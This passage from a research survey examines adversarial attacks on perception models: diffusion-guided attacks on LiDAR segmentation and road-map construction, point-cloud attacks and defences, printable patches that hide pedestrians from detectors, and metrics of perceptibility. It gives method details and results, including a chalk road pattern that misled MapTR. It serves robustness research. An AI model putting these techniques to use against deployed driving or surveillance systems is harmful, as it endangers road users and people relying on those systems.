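Bouras and colleagues emphasise that guidance with s = 6 transfers better than the pixel attack SegPGD with a budget of 0.004. But with a budget of 0.016, SegPGD did more damage to both networks than either guided attack in the table, and its scans were closer to real ones by the study's own measure of realism.

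That measure may be too insensitive to noise. In the high-strength examples, the pixel attacks covered the scans with static and the guided scan stayed smooth, yet the guided scan's distance from real scans was slightly greater than SegPGD's. With s = 3, the attacked scans scored closer to real ones than the clean generated scans did (98.6 compared with 106.9), but Bouras and colleagues do not consider this difference statistically meaningful.

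A more serious problem is that the networks score poorly on the generator's scans even before the attack. CENet's mIoU on these clean scans was only 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++'s was 18.91, both lower than on real scans. A 46.8% fall on CENet is therefore a drop from about 9.2 to 4.9. Bouras and colleagues report relative falls to separate the attack's effect from the generator's own errors, but relative falls don't measure how much damage the attack would do to a network that starts with a high score.

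The correct labels are also uncertain because they come from the map given to the generator. If guidance moves a wall or removes a car, a network that labels the new scan correctly still scores lower. The Chamfer distance, which compares each point with the nearest point in the other scan, roughly doubled from 0.52 to 1.02 as s rose from 3 to 6, so the guidance moved surfaces. Bouras and colleagues do not report checking whether the scans still matched their maps.

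### Road scenes that mislead map construction

A self-driving car can build a map of lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries from its cameras as it drives. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, searched a driving-scene generator for changes to the road surface that mislead MapTR, a model that builds such maps from six cameras. Their attack combines a search of the code with part of the diffusion process:

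1. Encode the six camera images and add a change of at most 0.5 to each number in the codes.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise and let the diffusion model remove it in six steps. The model also receives the true road map, which encourages it to keep the layout.
3. Decode the images, run MapTR and adjust the codes to make boundaries disappear from its map or to make false ones appear.
4. Repeat this for 30 rounds. An optional penalty, computed with CLIP, favours images that resemble "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface" and discourages warped cars and buildings.

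Without these restrictions, the generator could change the number of lanes or produce a different place altogether.

Wang and colleagues tested each goal on 100 scenes. When the goal was to remove boundaries, the generator attack reduced the number that MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced it to 2.28, and an adversarial patch at the roadside reduced it to 6.58. When the goal was to add false boundaries, the generator attack added 1.88 per scene, or 2.15 with the wet-road penalty, while PGD removed 1.82. PGD had full access to MapTR and a large budget, so it may have failed because it was poorly tuned for this goal.

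A 3 × 3 median filter restored 81% of the detections that PGD had suppressed, but only 36% of those suppressed by the generator attack. The gaps were similar for JPEG compression and diffusion purification. However, PGD was not adapted to these filters. Purification also removed 78% of the false boundaries that the generator attack had added.

Wang and colleagues asked two vision-language models whether images looked realistic, using 200 images per category. The models rated 80% and 84% of the generator attack's images as realistic, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the originals. The rates for PGD's images were 52% and 28%, but PGD's perturbation budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual one, so its noise was easy to see. Comparing the attacks at equal damage would be fairer.

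The two models also rarely agreed on which images were unrealistic (Cohen's κ was 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues note that κ tends to be low when most answers are the same, and they rely only on the ranking of the categories, which was the same for both models.

A realistic generated image can have a different correct map from the original scene. Wang and colleagues attribute the false boundaries to the generator's ability to create features that look like boundaries. If the generator draws a convincing kerb across the road, MapTR is correct to include it. Giving the generator the true map makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The vision-language models judged realism without checking the road layout.

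It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the search. In a test on three scenes, a code change limited to 0.08 suppressed 45.5% of detections, and raising the limit to 0.5 increased this to only 54.5%. Passing the images through the generator may therefore cause many of the errors by itself. Running the same pipeline without changing the code would show how many.

MapTR also makes similar mistakes without an attack. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of ordinary test samples. In two groups of the worst samples, a simple route planner using MapTR's map left the road 24% and 28% of the time, compared with 52% under the boundary-removal attack. This fits the view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors that a search makes easier to find.

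Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on a closed road. They searched for harmful ground patterns in images of that road, then copied the main shapes onto the asphalt in chalk. MapTR missed a real divider on one drive and detected a nonexistent crossing on another. This suggests that rough copies can work, but testing random chalk marks would show whether the particular pattern mattered.

### Reconstruction error

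In the tests by Shaar and colleagues, encoding and decoding alone changed a typical colour value by 12.8/255. This exceeds the usual limit of 8/255, so an attack with that limit would break it before the search began.

A simple correction is to add only the difference between two decoded images to the original:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀).

If the code does not change, neither does the image. However, x′ is usually not an image the decoder can produce, so the attacker loses the guarantee that motivated using a generator. Bouras and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each attacked scan with a clean scan from the same generator. This isolates the effect of guidance, but only on generated scans.

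### A generator's range is not the data manifold

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. It leaves out natural images that the generator cannot reproduce exactly, so an attacker may miss real errors. It also includes images that no camera would produce, because the decoder can generate images from codes unlike any used in its training. Shaar and colleagues blur the change in the code to limit the resulting artefacts, which build up during a long search.

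Most generators must produce some unnatural images if the data consist of separate groups. In these generators, a path of codes connects any two codes, and the decoder is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the code causes only a small change in the image. The image therefore changes without jumps along the path. If the path starts at a cat and ends at a car, and no natural images lie between the two groups, it must pass through images that belong to neither.

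For example, suppose an "image" is a single number and all natural images lie close to −1 or 1. A generator draws z from a standard normal distribution and outputs tanh(az). With a = 10, about 12% of its outputs lie between −0.9 and 0.9, where no natural images exist. With a = 100, the share falls to about 1.2%, but no finite value of a makes it zero.

Random samples then rarely land on the bridge, but an attacker who searches for high loss may find it. The classifier must label an image that is neither a cat nor a car, and that label may count as an error even though the image has no correct one.

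A steeper bridge also lets a smaller change in the code flip the label. With a = 100, a change of 0.03 is enough to move the image from −0.9 to 0.9, and so from one class to the other. Away from the bridge, the same change has almost no effect. A single cap on the code can therefore be too loose for some images and needlessly strict for others.

Using a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the bridges between classes, but bridges can remain within a class, for instance between rotary telephones and smartphones. Nobody knows how often natural photographs form separate groups, so it is unclear how much this problem affects large image generators.

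The attack can also miss natural images similar to the original, because the shape of the code space can put their codes far from the original's. Photographs of an object on a turntable form a loop, because a full turn returns to the first view. If a generator represents the angle by a number from 0 to 360, the views at 1° and 359° look almost the same but have codes far apart. An attacker who may only change the code slightly can't move from one to the other.

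## How are attacks kept on the surface of a three-dimensional object?

Attackers keep an altered 3D object plausible by holding its points on or near the original surface. A point that leaves the surface looks like a stray speck, and a simple statistical rule can remove it. In one comparison, deleting the ten most isolated of an object's 1,024 points stopped nearly all the adversarial examples from two early attacks, but only a sixth of those from an attack that preserved the surface's curvature.

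Printers and cameras blur fine detail and change some colours, so patterns printed on real objects have to be fairly smooth. Patches that also look like ordinary pictures are less effective at hiding people from detectors.

### Why stray points stand out

A point cloud is a list of (x, y, z) positions on the surface of an object, taken from a depth sensor or sampled from a computer model. Most experiments below use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes such as chairs and airplanes, usually with 1,024 points per object. The usual target is PointNet, an early network that computes features for each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points (max pooling).

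Point clouds lack the texture and shading that help to hide small changes in a photograph. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that people therefore judge a point cloud's shape mainly by depth and outline, where even a few stray points look like spikes.

### Statistical outlier removal

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, remove such points before classification:

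1. For each point i, compute dᵢ, its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean d̄ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud.
3. Keep only the points with dᵢ < d̄ + ασ.

They use k = 2 and α = 1.1. If d̄ is 0.05 and σ is 0.01, the cutoff is 0.061. If an attacker lifts a point 0.1 above a flat part of the surface, it is at least 0.1 from every point that stayed there, and the rule drops it. If the point slides 0.1 along the surface instead, it lands among other points, typically about 0.05 from the nearest ones, and the rule usually keeps it.

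The rule also misses small lifts. A point whose neighbours lie 0.05 to the side can rise by almost 0.035 before its distance from them, √(0.05² + 0.035²), reaches 0.061. An attacker can lift a whole patch of the surface further, because points that move together keep their distances from each other. A smooth ramp likewise passes through an averaging filter for images.

Outlier removal also deletes legitimate points. If the distances followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 1.1 standard deviations above the mean would remove about 14% of an unattacked object's points. In Zhou and colleagues' test, outlier removal lowered PointNet's accuracy on unattacked objects only from 88.3% to 86.5%.

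### Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

The first attacks on point clouds adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack. In 2018, Xiang and colleagues either moved existing points, with a penalty on the L2 size of the movement, or added new points. For added points they needed a distance between two sets of different sizes. The Chamfer distance between the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′ is

C(P′, P) = mean over p′ of min ‖p′ − p‖² + mean over p of min ‖p − p′‖²,

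where each minimum runs over the points of the other cloud. The Hausdorff distance, in the one-sided form that Wen and colleagues use, keeps only the worst case:

H(P′, P) = max over p′ of min ‖p′ − p‖².

The two distances penalise different changes. Suppose an attacker lifts one of 1,024 points 0.3 off the surface. The Chamfer distance is about 0.00009, because it averages over all the points, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.09. If the attacker instead moves every point by 0.01, the Chamfer distance can rise to 0.0002, while the Hausdorff distance falls to at most 0.0001. The Chamfer distance also violates the triangle inequality, so Tramèr's theorem about detectors and classifiers does not cover attacks limited by Chamfer distance.

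Zhou and colleagues tested outlier removal against these attacks and compared it with deleting 500 points at random. The table shows PointNet's accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| Moved points, L2 penalty | 0.7% | 81.4% | 64.7% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 12.7% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Added points, Chamfer penalty | 11.8% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

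Outlier removal clearly beat random deletion only against attacks that moved points. The two defences worked equally well against attacks that added points. This suggests that the attacks with added points failed mainly because they relied on particular points, and removing enough of those points by any method broke the attack.

Max pooling helps explain this fragility. A point that does not supply the largest value of any feature has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack does not move it. Once a defence deletes the altered points, these unmoved points supply the largest values, and they still describe the original shape.

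### Projection onto the mesh

A computer model of an object usually stores its surface as a mesh of flat triangles. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, use this mesh to keep every point exactly on the surface. If a point p′ came from a triangle with corner t and unit normal n (the direction perpendicular to the triangle), they replace it by

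p′ − n[n·(p′ − t)],

which removes its height above the triangle's plane. If the result lies outside the triangle, they move it back to the edge. The object keeps its shape, and only the density of the points changes.

The experiments tested PointNet on 16 easily distinguished classes. Outlier removal used ten neighbours and a cutoff of one standard deviation. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, and the table shows PointNet's error rate on objects it had originally classified correctly.

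| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.6% | 0 |
| Iterated gradient attack | 74.2% | 16.2% | 0.6 |
| Same, all points move equally far per step | 64.5% | 19.7% | 0.7 |
| Same, no move longer than the average gap between neighbours | 45.2% | 10.9% | 0.4 |
| Same, projected onto the triangles | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0.2 |

Projection made the attack almost harmless. After outlier removal, the projected attack caused no more errors than outlier removal does by itself. On all 40 classes, some of which even people find hard to tell apart, projection reduced the attack's success rate from 90.1% to 26.0%. A larger budget raised it to only 30 to 40%.

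Part of this loss probably comes from confining each point to its own triangle. Where a mesh has many small triangles, as on a curved vase, a point can hardly move. Letting points cross into neighbouring triangles would show how much of the loss comes from the surface constraint itself.

An attacker can also stay exactly on the surface by deleting points. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, deleting 200 well-chosen points reduced PointNet's accuracy to 39.1%. Outlier removal lowered accuracy further, to 36.8%, because it deleted more of the object. Filling the gaps with a network that adds points raised accuracy to 48.1%.

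### Matching the curvature

GeoA3, the attack by Wen and colleagues, lets points leave the surface but penalises changes in its local shape. It measures the curvature at a point p as

κ(p) = (1/k) Σ |(q − p)·n| / ‖q − p‖,

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours q, and n is the surface normal at p. On a flat area, every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so κ is 0. If the attacker lifts p by 0.1 and its neighbours lie 0.05 to the side, κ rises to 0.89.

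The attack compares each altered point with the nearest original point and penalises the squared difference in κ. It therefore allows the edge of a table to stay sharp but keeps the attacker from roughening the top, much as image-guided smoothing allows sharp changes only where the image has them. The full objective is

L + β(Chamfer + 0.1 · Hausdorff + curvature difference),

where L is the loss for reaching a chosen wrong label. As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, a binary search sets β.

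Wen and colleagues attacked 250 objects from ten classes, trying to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine classes. They compared GeoA3 with Xiang and colleagues' attack, Liu and colleagues' attack without projection, and a 2020 attack by Tsai and colleagues that penalises the Chamfer distance and the spacing of neighbouring points. The table shows each attack's success rate after outlier removal deleted a given share of the points.

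| Attack | None deleted | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 100% | 23.8% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 83.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 11.7% |

GeoA3 also uses a loss that keeps raising the model's confidence in the wrong label after the attack has succeeded, whereas the standard loss stops at that point. With the standard loss, GeoA3 succeeded 78.6% of the time after 1% of the points were deleted, but only 21.2% after 10% were deleted. Giving Xiang and colleagues' attack GeoA3's loss raised its success rate at 1% deletion only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The geometric penalties therefore explain most of GeoA3's advantage when few points are deleted, and the loss matters more as more points are deleted.

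Of the three penalties, the Hausdorff distance mattered most. Without it, success after 1% deletion fell to 24.5%, compared with 53.9% without the curvature term and 82.2% without the Chamfer distance.

In 1,500 online comparisons, participants picked GeoA3's version 82% of the time as closer to the original than Xiang and colleagues' version. They compared two altered clouds with each other, so the result does not show that GeoA3's changes are imperceptible.

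### Attackers who expect outlier removal

An attacker who knows about outlier removal can defeat it without a surface constraint. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) attacks the full DUP-Net defence, which removes outliers and then adds points with a second network. Zhou and colleagues had argued that the removal step would be hard to attack because it has no useful gradient. In each round, Sun and colleagues worked out which points the removal step would keep, treated that choice as fixed, and computed the gradient through those points.

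This reduced the defended model's accuracy from 84.5% to 0%. The mean L2 distance rose from 0.77 to 1.62, so the defence made the attacker change the cloud about twice as much. Sun and colleagues judged the altered clouds almost indistinguishable from the originals but did not test this on other people.

Even the attack called naive PGD reduced the defended model's accuracy to 5.4%, with each coordinate limited to a change of 0.01 on objects that extend from −1 to 1. Such small changes rarely create outliers. The weakness of the early attacks was that they moved a few points a long way, which an L∞ budget prevents.

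Adversarial training did better, although max pooling limited its benefit. Sun and colleagues replaced max pooling with a learned operation on the sorted feature values, which raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained PointNet under attack from about 18.5% to 47.0%.

### A learned field that pulls points back

A mesh is often unavailable for scanned objects. Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, replace it with a denoising network. The network learns from noisy point clouds in which direction the density of points increases, so from any position in space it can give a direction F towards the surface. If d is the direction in which the ordinary attack would move a point, the new direction is

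d + 0.5‖p′ − p‖ · F/‖F‖.

The pull grows with the distance between the altered point p′ and its original position p, so it hardly restricts the first steps.

Tang and colleagues ran each attack until it fooled PointNet on every object, accepting any wrong label, and compared the distances.

| Attack | Chamfer | Hausdorff | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00072 | 0.050 | 0.98 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.00061 | 0.044 | 0.86 |
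| GeoA3 | 0.00046 | 0.0050 | 1.31 |
| Tang and colleagues, without the field | 0.00023 | 0.0052 | 0.72 |
| Tang and colleagues, with the field | 0.00011 | 0.0036 | 0.37 |

GeoA3 moved points farther in total than Xiang and colleagues' attack, but its Hausdorff distance was nearly nine times smaller. GeoA3 avoids large outliers by spreading the change over more points.

Adding the field nearly halved the L2 distance, so the version without it must have missed smaller solutions, as the plain Carlini–Wagner attack did in the comparison with image-guided smoothing. The field also improved other attacks, but it could not make a rough attack smooth. Adding it to PGD lowered the Hausdorff distance only from 0.050 to 0.044.

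Tang and colleagues did not test outlier removal. The small Hausdorff distance suggests that few points would stand out as outliers. But an attack that moves points just far enough to change the label may fail if a few of them are removed, even if none is an outlier.

### Changing the topology

Topology describes features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as separate parts, loops and enclosed cavities. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) changes these features to fool classifiers. These topological features can be found in a point cloud by growing a ball around every point at the same rate. As the balls merge, loops and cavities appear and later fill in. A feature's lifetime is the range of ball sizes over which it exists. The attack first shortens the lifetimes of the 50 longest-lived features of each kind, then lengthens them.

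The attack limits visible damage with geometric penalties on the Chamfer distance, changes in the normals and curvature, and differences between the movements of neighbouring points. After every step, it also removes the part of each point's movement perpendicular to the original surface and caps the total movement at 0.55.

Topo-ADV fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects, but its topology terms contributed little. The classification loss alone succeeded on 99.19%, and adding only the topology terms to it gave 99.09%. In the full objective, the classification loss has 10,000 times the weight of the topology terms. As printed, one of these terms has the wrong sign, because minimising it would keep the topology similar to the original's.

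The topology changed, mainly in the cavities. Nampoothiry and colleagues did not measure how much it changes when an attack uses only the classification loss. Any method of moving points rearranges the small gaps between them, so other attacks may have a similar effect.

The paper reports a mean Chamfer distance of 0.0024, a Hausdorff distance of 0.23 and an L2 distance of 0.54. The Chamfer distance is not comparable with those in the table above because the paper's formula does not square the distances. The Hausdorff distance is surprisingly large. If it is an ordinary distance on objects scaled to a radius of 1, some points end up 0.23 away from every original point, more than twice the lift in the worked example. Outlier removal might catch such points, but the paper does not test it.

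A point can end up far from the surface because it moves in a straight line while the surface curves. Moving a point sideways by the permitted 0.55 puts it 0.14 from the surface of a ball of radius 1, but 0.50 from the surface of a chair leg of radius 0.05.

### Sliding points or deforming the object

An attack that only slides points along the surface changes the sampled points but leaves the object unchanged, so a new scan of the object would remove the attack. IF-Defense imitates such a scan. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), it removes outliers, estimates the surface with a neural network, and rearranges the points so that they are evenly spaced and close to that surface. This should undo changes in density as well as spikes.

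Wen and colleagues attack the object itself by keeping only the part of each point's movement that is perpendicular to the surface, the opposite of the projection in Topo-ADV. This makes the surface swell or shrink. They also add a penalty for uneven spacing between points. They then build a new mesh from the altered points and sample fresh points from it. With these fresh points, the attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against PointNet and 8.2 to 11.2% against two later networks. Tsai and colleagues' attack reached 14.8% against PointNet.

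Wen and colleagues also 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the objects that had survived this test, and 11 still fooled PointNet. If those 15 were typical, about 14% of all attacked objects would fool it after printing. Deformation can survive a new scan, which sliding does not, but it has to change the shape that sliding preserves.

### Patterns for printers and cameras

An attacker can also print a pattern on a real object without changing its shape. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems identify the wearer as someone else. They added a non-printability score to the total-variation penalty mentioned earlier. For each pixel, the score multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and each colour in a set that the printer can reproduce, so it is zero if the pixel's colour matches any of them.

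Printed attacks need such a restriction because inks cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. The printer substitutes the nearest colour it can make, which changes the pattern in ways the attacker did not plan.

Smoothness matters because each camera pixel records the average light from a small area. If a camera has a 60° field of view and takes images 640 pixels wide, a patch 24 cm wide covers about 89 pixels at 1.5 m but only 13 at 10 m, where each pixel averages almost 2 cm of the patch. At that distance a fine checkerboard would blur to grey, but broad areas of colour would still be visible. Small errors in alignment also matter less with broad areas, because a slight shift affects only their borders.

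Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, use a simpler penalty in their attack, TriPatch:

(μ − 0.5)² + max(0, σ_min − σ) + λ‖∇p‖²,

where μ is the patch's mean brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its pixel values, and ∇p contains the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term avoids very dark or very bright patches, the second preserves some contrast, and the third favours smoothness. Squaring the differences makes sharp edges more expensive than gradual changes. A jump of 1 costs 1, but ten steps of 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total, whereas total variation charges 1 for both. The penalty does not check whether individual colours are printable, and a patch that is half black and half white would satisfy the first term perfectly.

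During training, Yan and colleagues also vary the brightness, rotation, scale and perspective and add random noise so that the patch works under many conditions. They tested 24 cm printed patches on people at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and viewing angle. They call 1.5 m far-range, but surveillance cameras are often much farther away and would blur the patch more.

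### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

A smooth, printable patch can still be conspicuous. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that strong wearable patches often have high contrast, which makes them less plausible. To make a patch look natural, an attacker can search a generative model's codes, as in the attacks on whole images described earlier. Each round, the attacker pastes the generated picture onto photographs of people and changes the code to lower the detector's confidence that anyone is there. CamoPatch instead matches the patch to the texture around it.

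The generator controls only what the patch looks like. The plausibility of the scene also depends on where the patch appears, since a picture of a dog is more ordinary on a T-shirt than on a car bonnet.

### Human ratings of physical attacks

Many claims that an attack looks natural have little evidence behind them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty described their attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

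Li and colleagues then collected ratings themselves. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 images of cars with one of five attacks, ordinary decorative paint, or no pattern, varying the distance, viewing angle, lighting and background. Each of 126 participants looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Every image received at least ten ratings.

Cars without a pattern averaged a naturalness rating of 3.93, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Three of the other attacks base their pattern on an ordinary picture. Replacing that picture with one of a cat, the most natural of those tested, raised their ratings by only 5 to 8%. Since these attacks averaged below 2.77, the increase was at most 0.22 points, compared with a gap of at least 1.16 to the unaltered cars.

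Viewing conditions mattered more, changing ratings by up to 35%. Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The UPC attack scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 m and from some angles. A study that shows each attack from a single viewpoint could therefore misjudge which one looks more natural overall.

The participants were young people recruited on a university campus and knew they were rating naturalness. A driver who isn't looking for anything unusual might notice less. The simulator also limits the result, because even unaltered cars scored more than a point below the maximum.

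### The cost of naturalness in detection

Yan and colleagues' comparison roughly shows how much a natural appearance weakens a patch. They attacked eight pedestrian detectors on INRIA, a set of street photographs, and measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. They counted each detector's results on the unaltered photographs as correct, so its mAP is 100% without an attack, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

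AdvPatch (2019) has no naturalness constraints other than smoothness and printable colours. NAP searches the images that a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, can produce for a natural-looking patch.

| Detector | AdvPatch | NAP | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 12.0% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
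| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 25.5% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 24.1% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Average | 16.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |

NAP was weaker than AdvPatch against every detector, by 1 percentage point (YOLOv3-tiny) to 21 points (YOLOv3), with an average of 7. It still reduced the detectors' performance by about three quarters. UPC, which also hides its pattern in an ordinary picture, was much weaker and left the detectors with an average mAP of 58%.

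These gaps only roughly measure the loss in attack strength, because the attacks also differ in their losses and training. TriPatch, for example, leads partly because it is trained not only to lower the detector's confidence but also to shift the predicted boxes away from people and disrupt the step that merges overlapping boxes. The table also gives TriPatch's best results, with each patch trained on the detector it attacks. When Yan and colleagues trained it on one detector and tested it on another, the mAP was as high as 44%.

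Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is unknown how much more natural NAP's patches looked to people than the others. They also did not test TriPatch without its smoothness penalty, which would have shown how much smoothness weakens the attack. They acknowledge that their patches could look more natural and suggest disguising them as common patterns.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists the 2019 patch as lowering YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 25.5%, while Yan and colleagues measured 5.7% for the same method and detector.

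A naturalistic patch is a weaker attack, but it may get past defences more easily. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that such patches are hard to defend against because their pixels resemble ordinary image data, so defences that look for unusual regions miss them. The paper concludes that high frequencies, the usual explanation, are not the main factor. Retraining the defences on a large collection of adversarial patches improved them considerably.

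## How can one tell whether an adversarial example looks plausible?

The most reliable way is to mix adversarial examples with real images and ask people which ones look altered. Automated scores are easier to obtain, but they agree poorly with people's ratings, and many measure how far an image is from its original rather than how plausible it looks. In a 2025 study, nearly 400 participants rated the images from all seven attacks as less real than ordinary photographs. The two attacks with the most realistic images rarely caused the classifier to make a mistake.

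### Why a norm is a poor measure

The norm of a perturbation is not a reliable measure of how visible it is. Moving a photograph one pixel to the right is almost impossible to see but changes nearly every pixel value. In a 224 × 224 colour image whose neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, the shift has an L2 norm of about 19. Where a dark roof meets a bright sky, single values can change by 0.8, which is 25 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Noise of ±8/255 on a 50 × 50 patch of clear sky has an L2 norm of only 2.7 but can be visible as grain. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight shifts and rotations, and adds that a norm treats all pixels alike although some matter more to people than others.

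Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm matches what people notice. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to the photograph in small steps until they could just see it. The study used ten kinds of change, including FGSM and PGD noise. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

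People do not notice every kind of change at the same L2 norm. On the macaw image, participants noticed PGD noise at a median norm of 1,049, measured on the 0–255 scale. When every colour value moved by the same amount towards mid-grey, they noticed the change only at 4,402. Spread over the whole image, these norms correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 steps per colour value.

A comparison using the cat picture rules out all the other norms too. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values by equal amounts, either scattered over the picture or concentrated around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes are the same size in every norm. Participants noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37.

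Changing more pixels can even make a change harder to see. In the panda picture, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps, and the same change to the whole picture at a median of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

Sen and colleagues found that the L3 norm fitted the answers best of all the measures they tried, but its values still varied widely. They also surveyed 32 papers, of which 27 had used pixel norms in attacks, and half of those 27 had done so only because earlier papers did.

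### Comparing an image with its original

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images. For windows with means μ and μ′, standard deviations σ and σ′, and covariance c, it is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

The first factors compare brightness, and the second compare contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. According to *Gaussian Splatting* (2024), a review of methods for reconstructing 3D scenes, the usual window is 11 × 11 pixels, with more weight on the centre. An image's score is the average over all windows.

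The table applies the formula to single windows with a mean of 0.5. The textures have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Change | Typical pixel change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat window, brightened by 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.998 |
| Flat window, noise of ±8/255 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Textured window, noise of ±8/255 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Coarse texture (correlation between neighbours 0.9), shifted one pixel | 0.09 | 0.90 |
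| Fine texture (correlation 0.5), shifted one pixel | 0.20 | 0.51 |

SSIM improves on a norm because it gives noise a much lower score on a flat area than in a texture that hides it. It also scores the shifted coarse texture higher than noise on a flat area, although the shift changes the pixels more. But it compares windows position by position, so shifting a fine texture by one pixel scores almost as badly as visible grain. Multi-scale SSIM repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that it still does not check whether the meaning is preserved.

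LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the neural-network score used earlier. If Fₗ(x) stands for the features in layer l and wₗ for a set of weights, then

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ mean over positions ‖wₗ(Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′))‖².

A value of 0 means the features are the same. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang and Isola (2018) collected many human judgements of image similarity and used them to calibrate the features. Deep features matched human judgements much better than SSIM or Euclidean distance did, even when the network was trained without labels.

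However, LPIPS depends on a neural network, and adversarial noise can mislead it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel that make the LPIPS distance large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with two images that people and the metrics rank the same way by similarity to a reference. An imperceptible change can then reverse the metrics' ranking without changing people's.

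Sen and colleagues found a similar distortion with a simpler network distance. When participants could just notice the change to the macaw image, the activations in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3 had moved by a median of 13.6 under PGD noise, but only 1.8 under scattered red dots. PGD is designed to change a network's features, so a distance between features can overstate how visible its noise is. An attacker can also optimize for a low LPIPS score, which makes the score weaker evidence of how the images look to people.

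Neither score has a fixed threshold for visibility. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has the following averages:

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

According to the paper, a lower LPIPS score supports a claim that an image is less distorted, but not that the change is imperceptible. Comparing the score with that of a familiar change can help to interpret it. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the perturbations scored about the same as cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and worse than light JPEG compression. But two changes with equal scores are not necessarily equally visible, since a perturbation can leave grain in the sky that a crop would not.

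SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, so they can help judge whether a change is imperceptible, but not whether the resulting image is plausible. If the original is a photograph of a dog, an ordinary photograph of the same dog in another pose would score badly on both metrics despite being plausible.

### Comparing two sets of images

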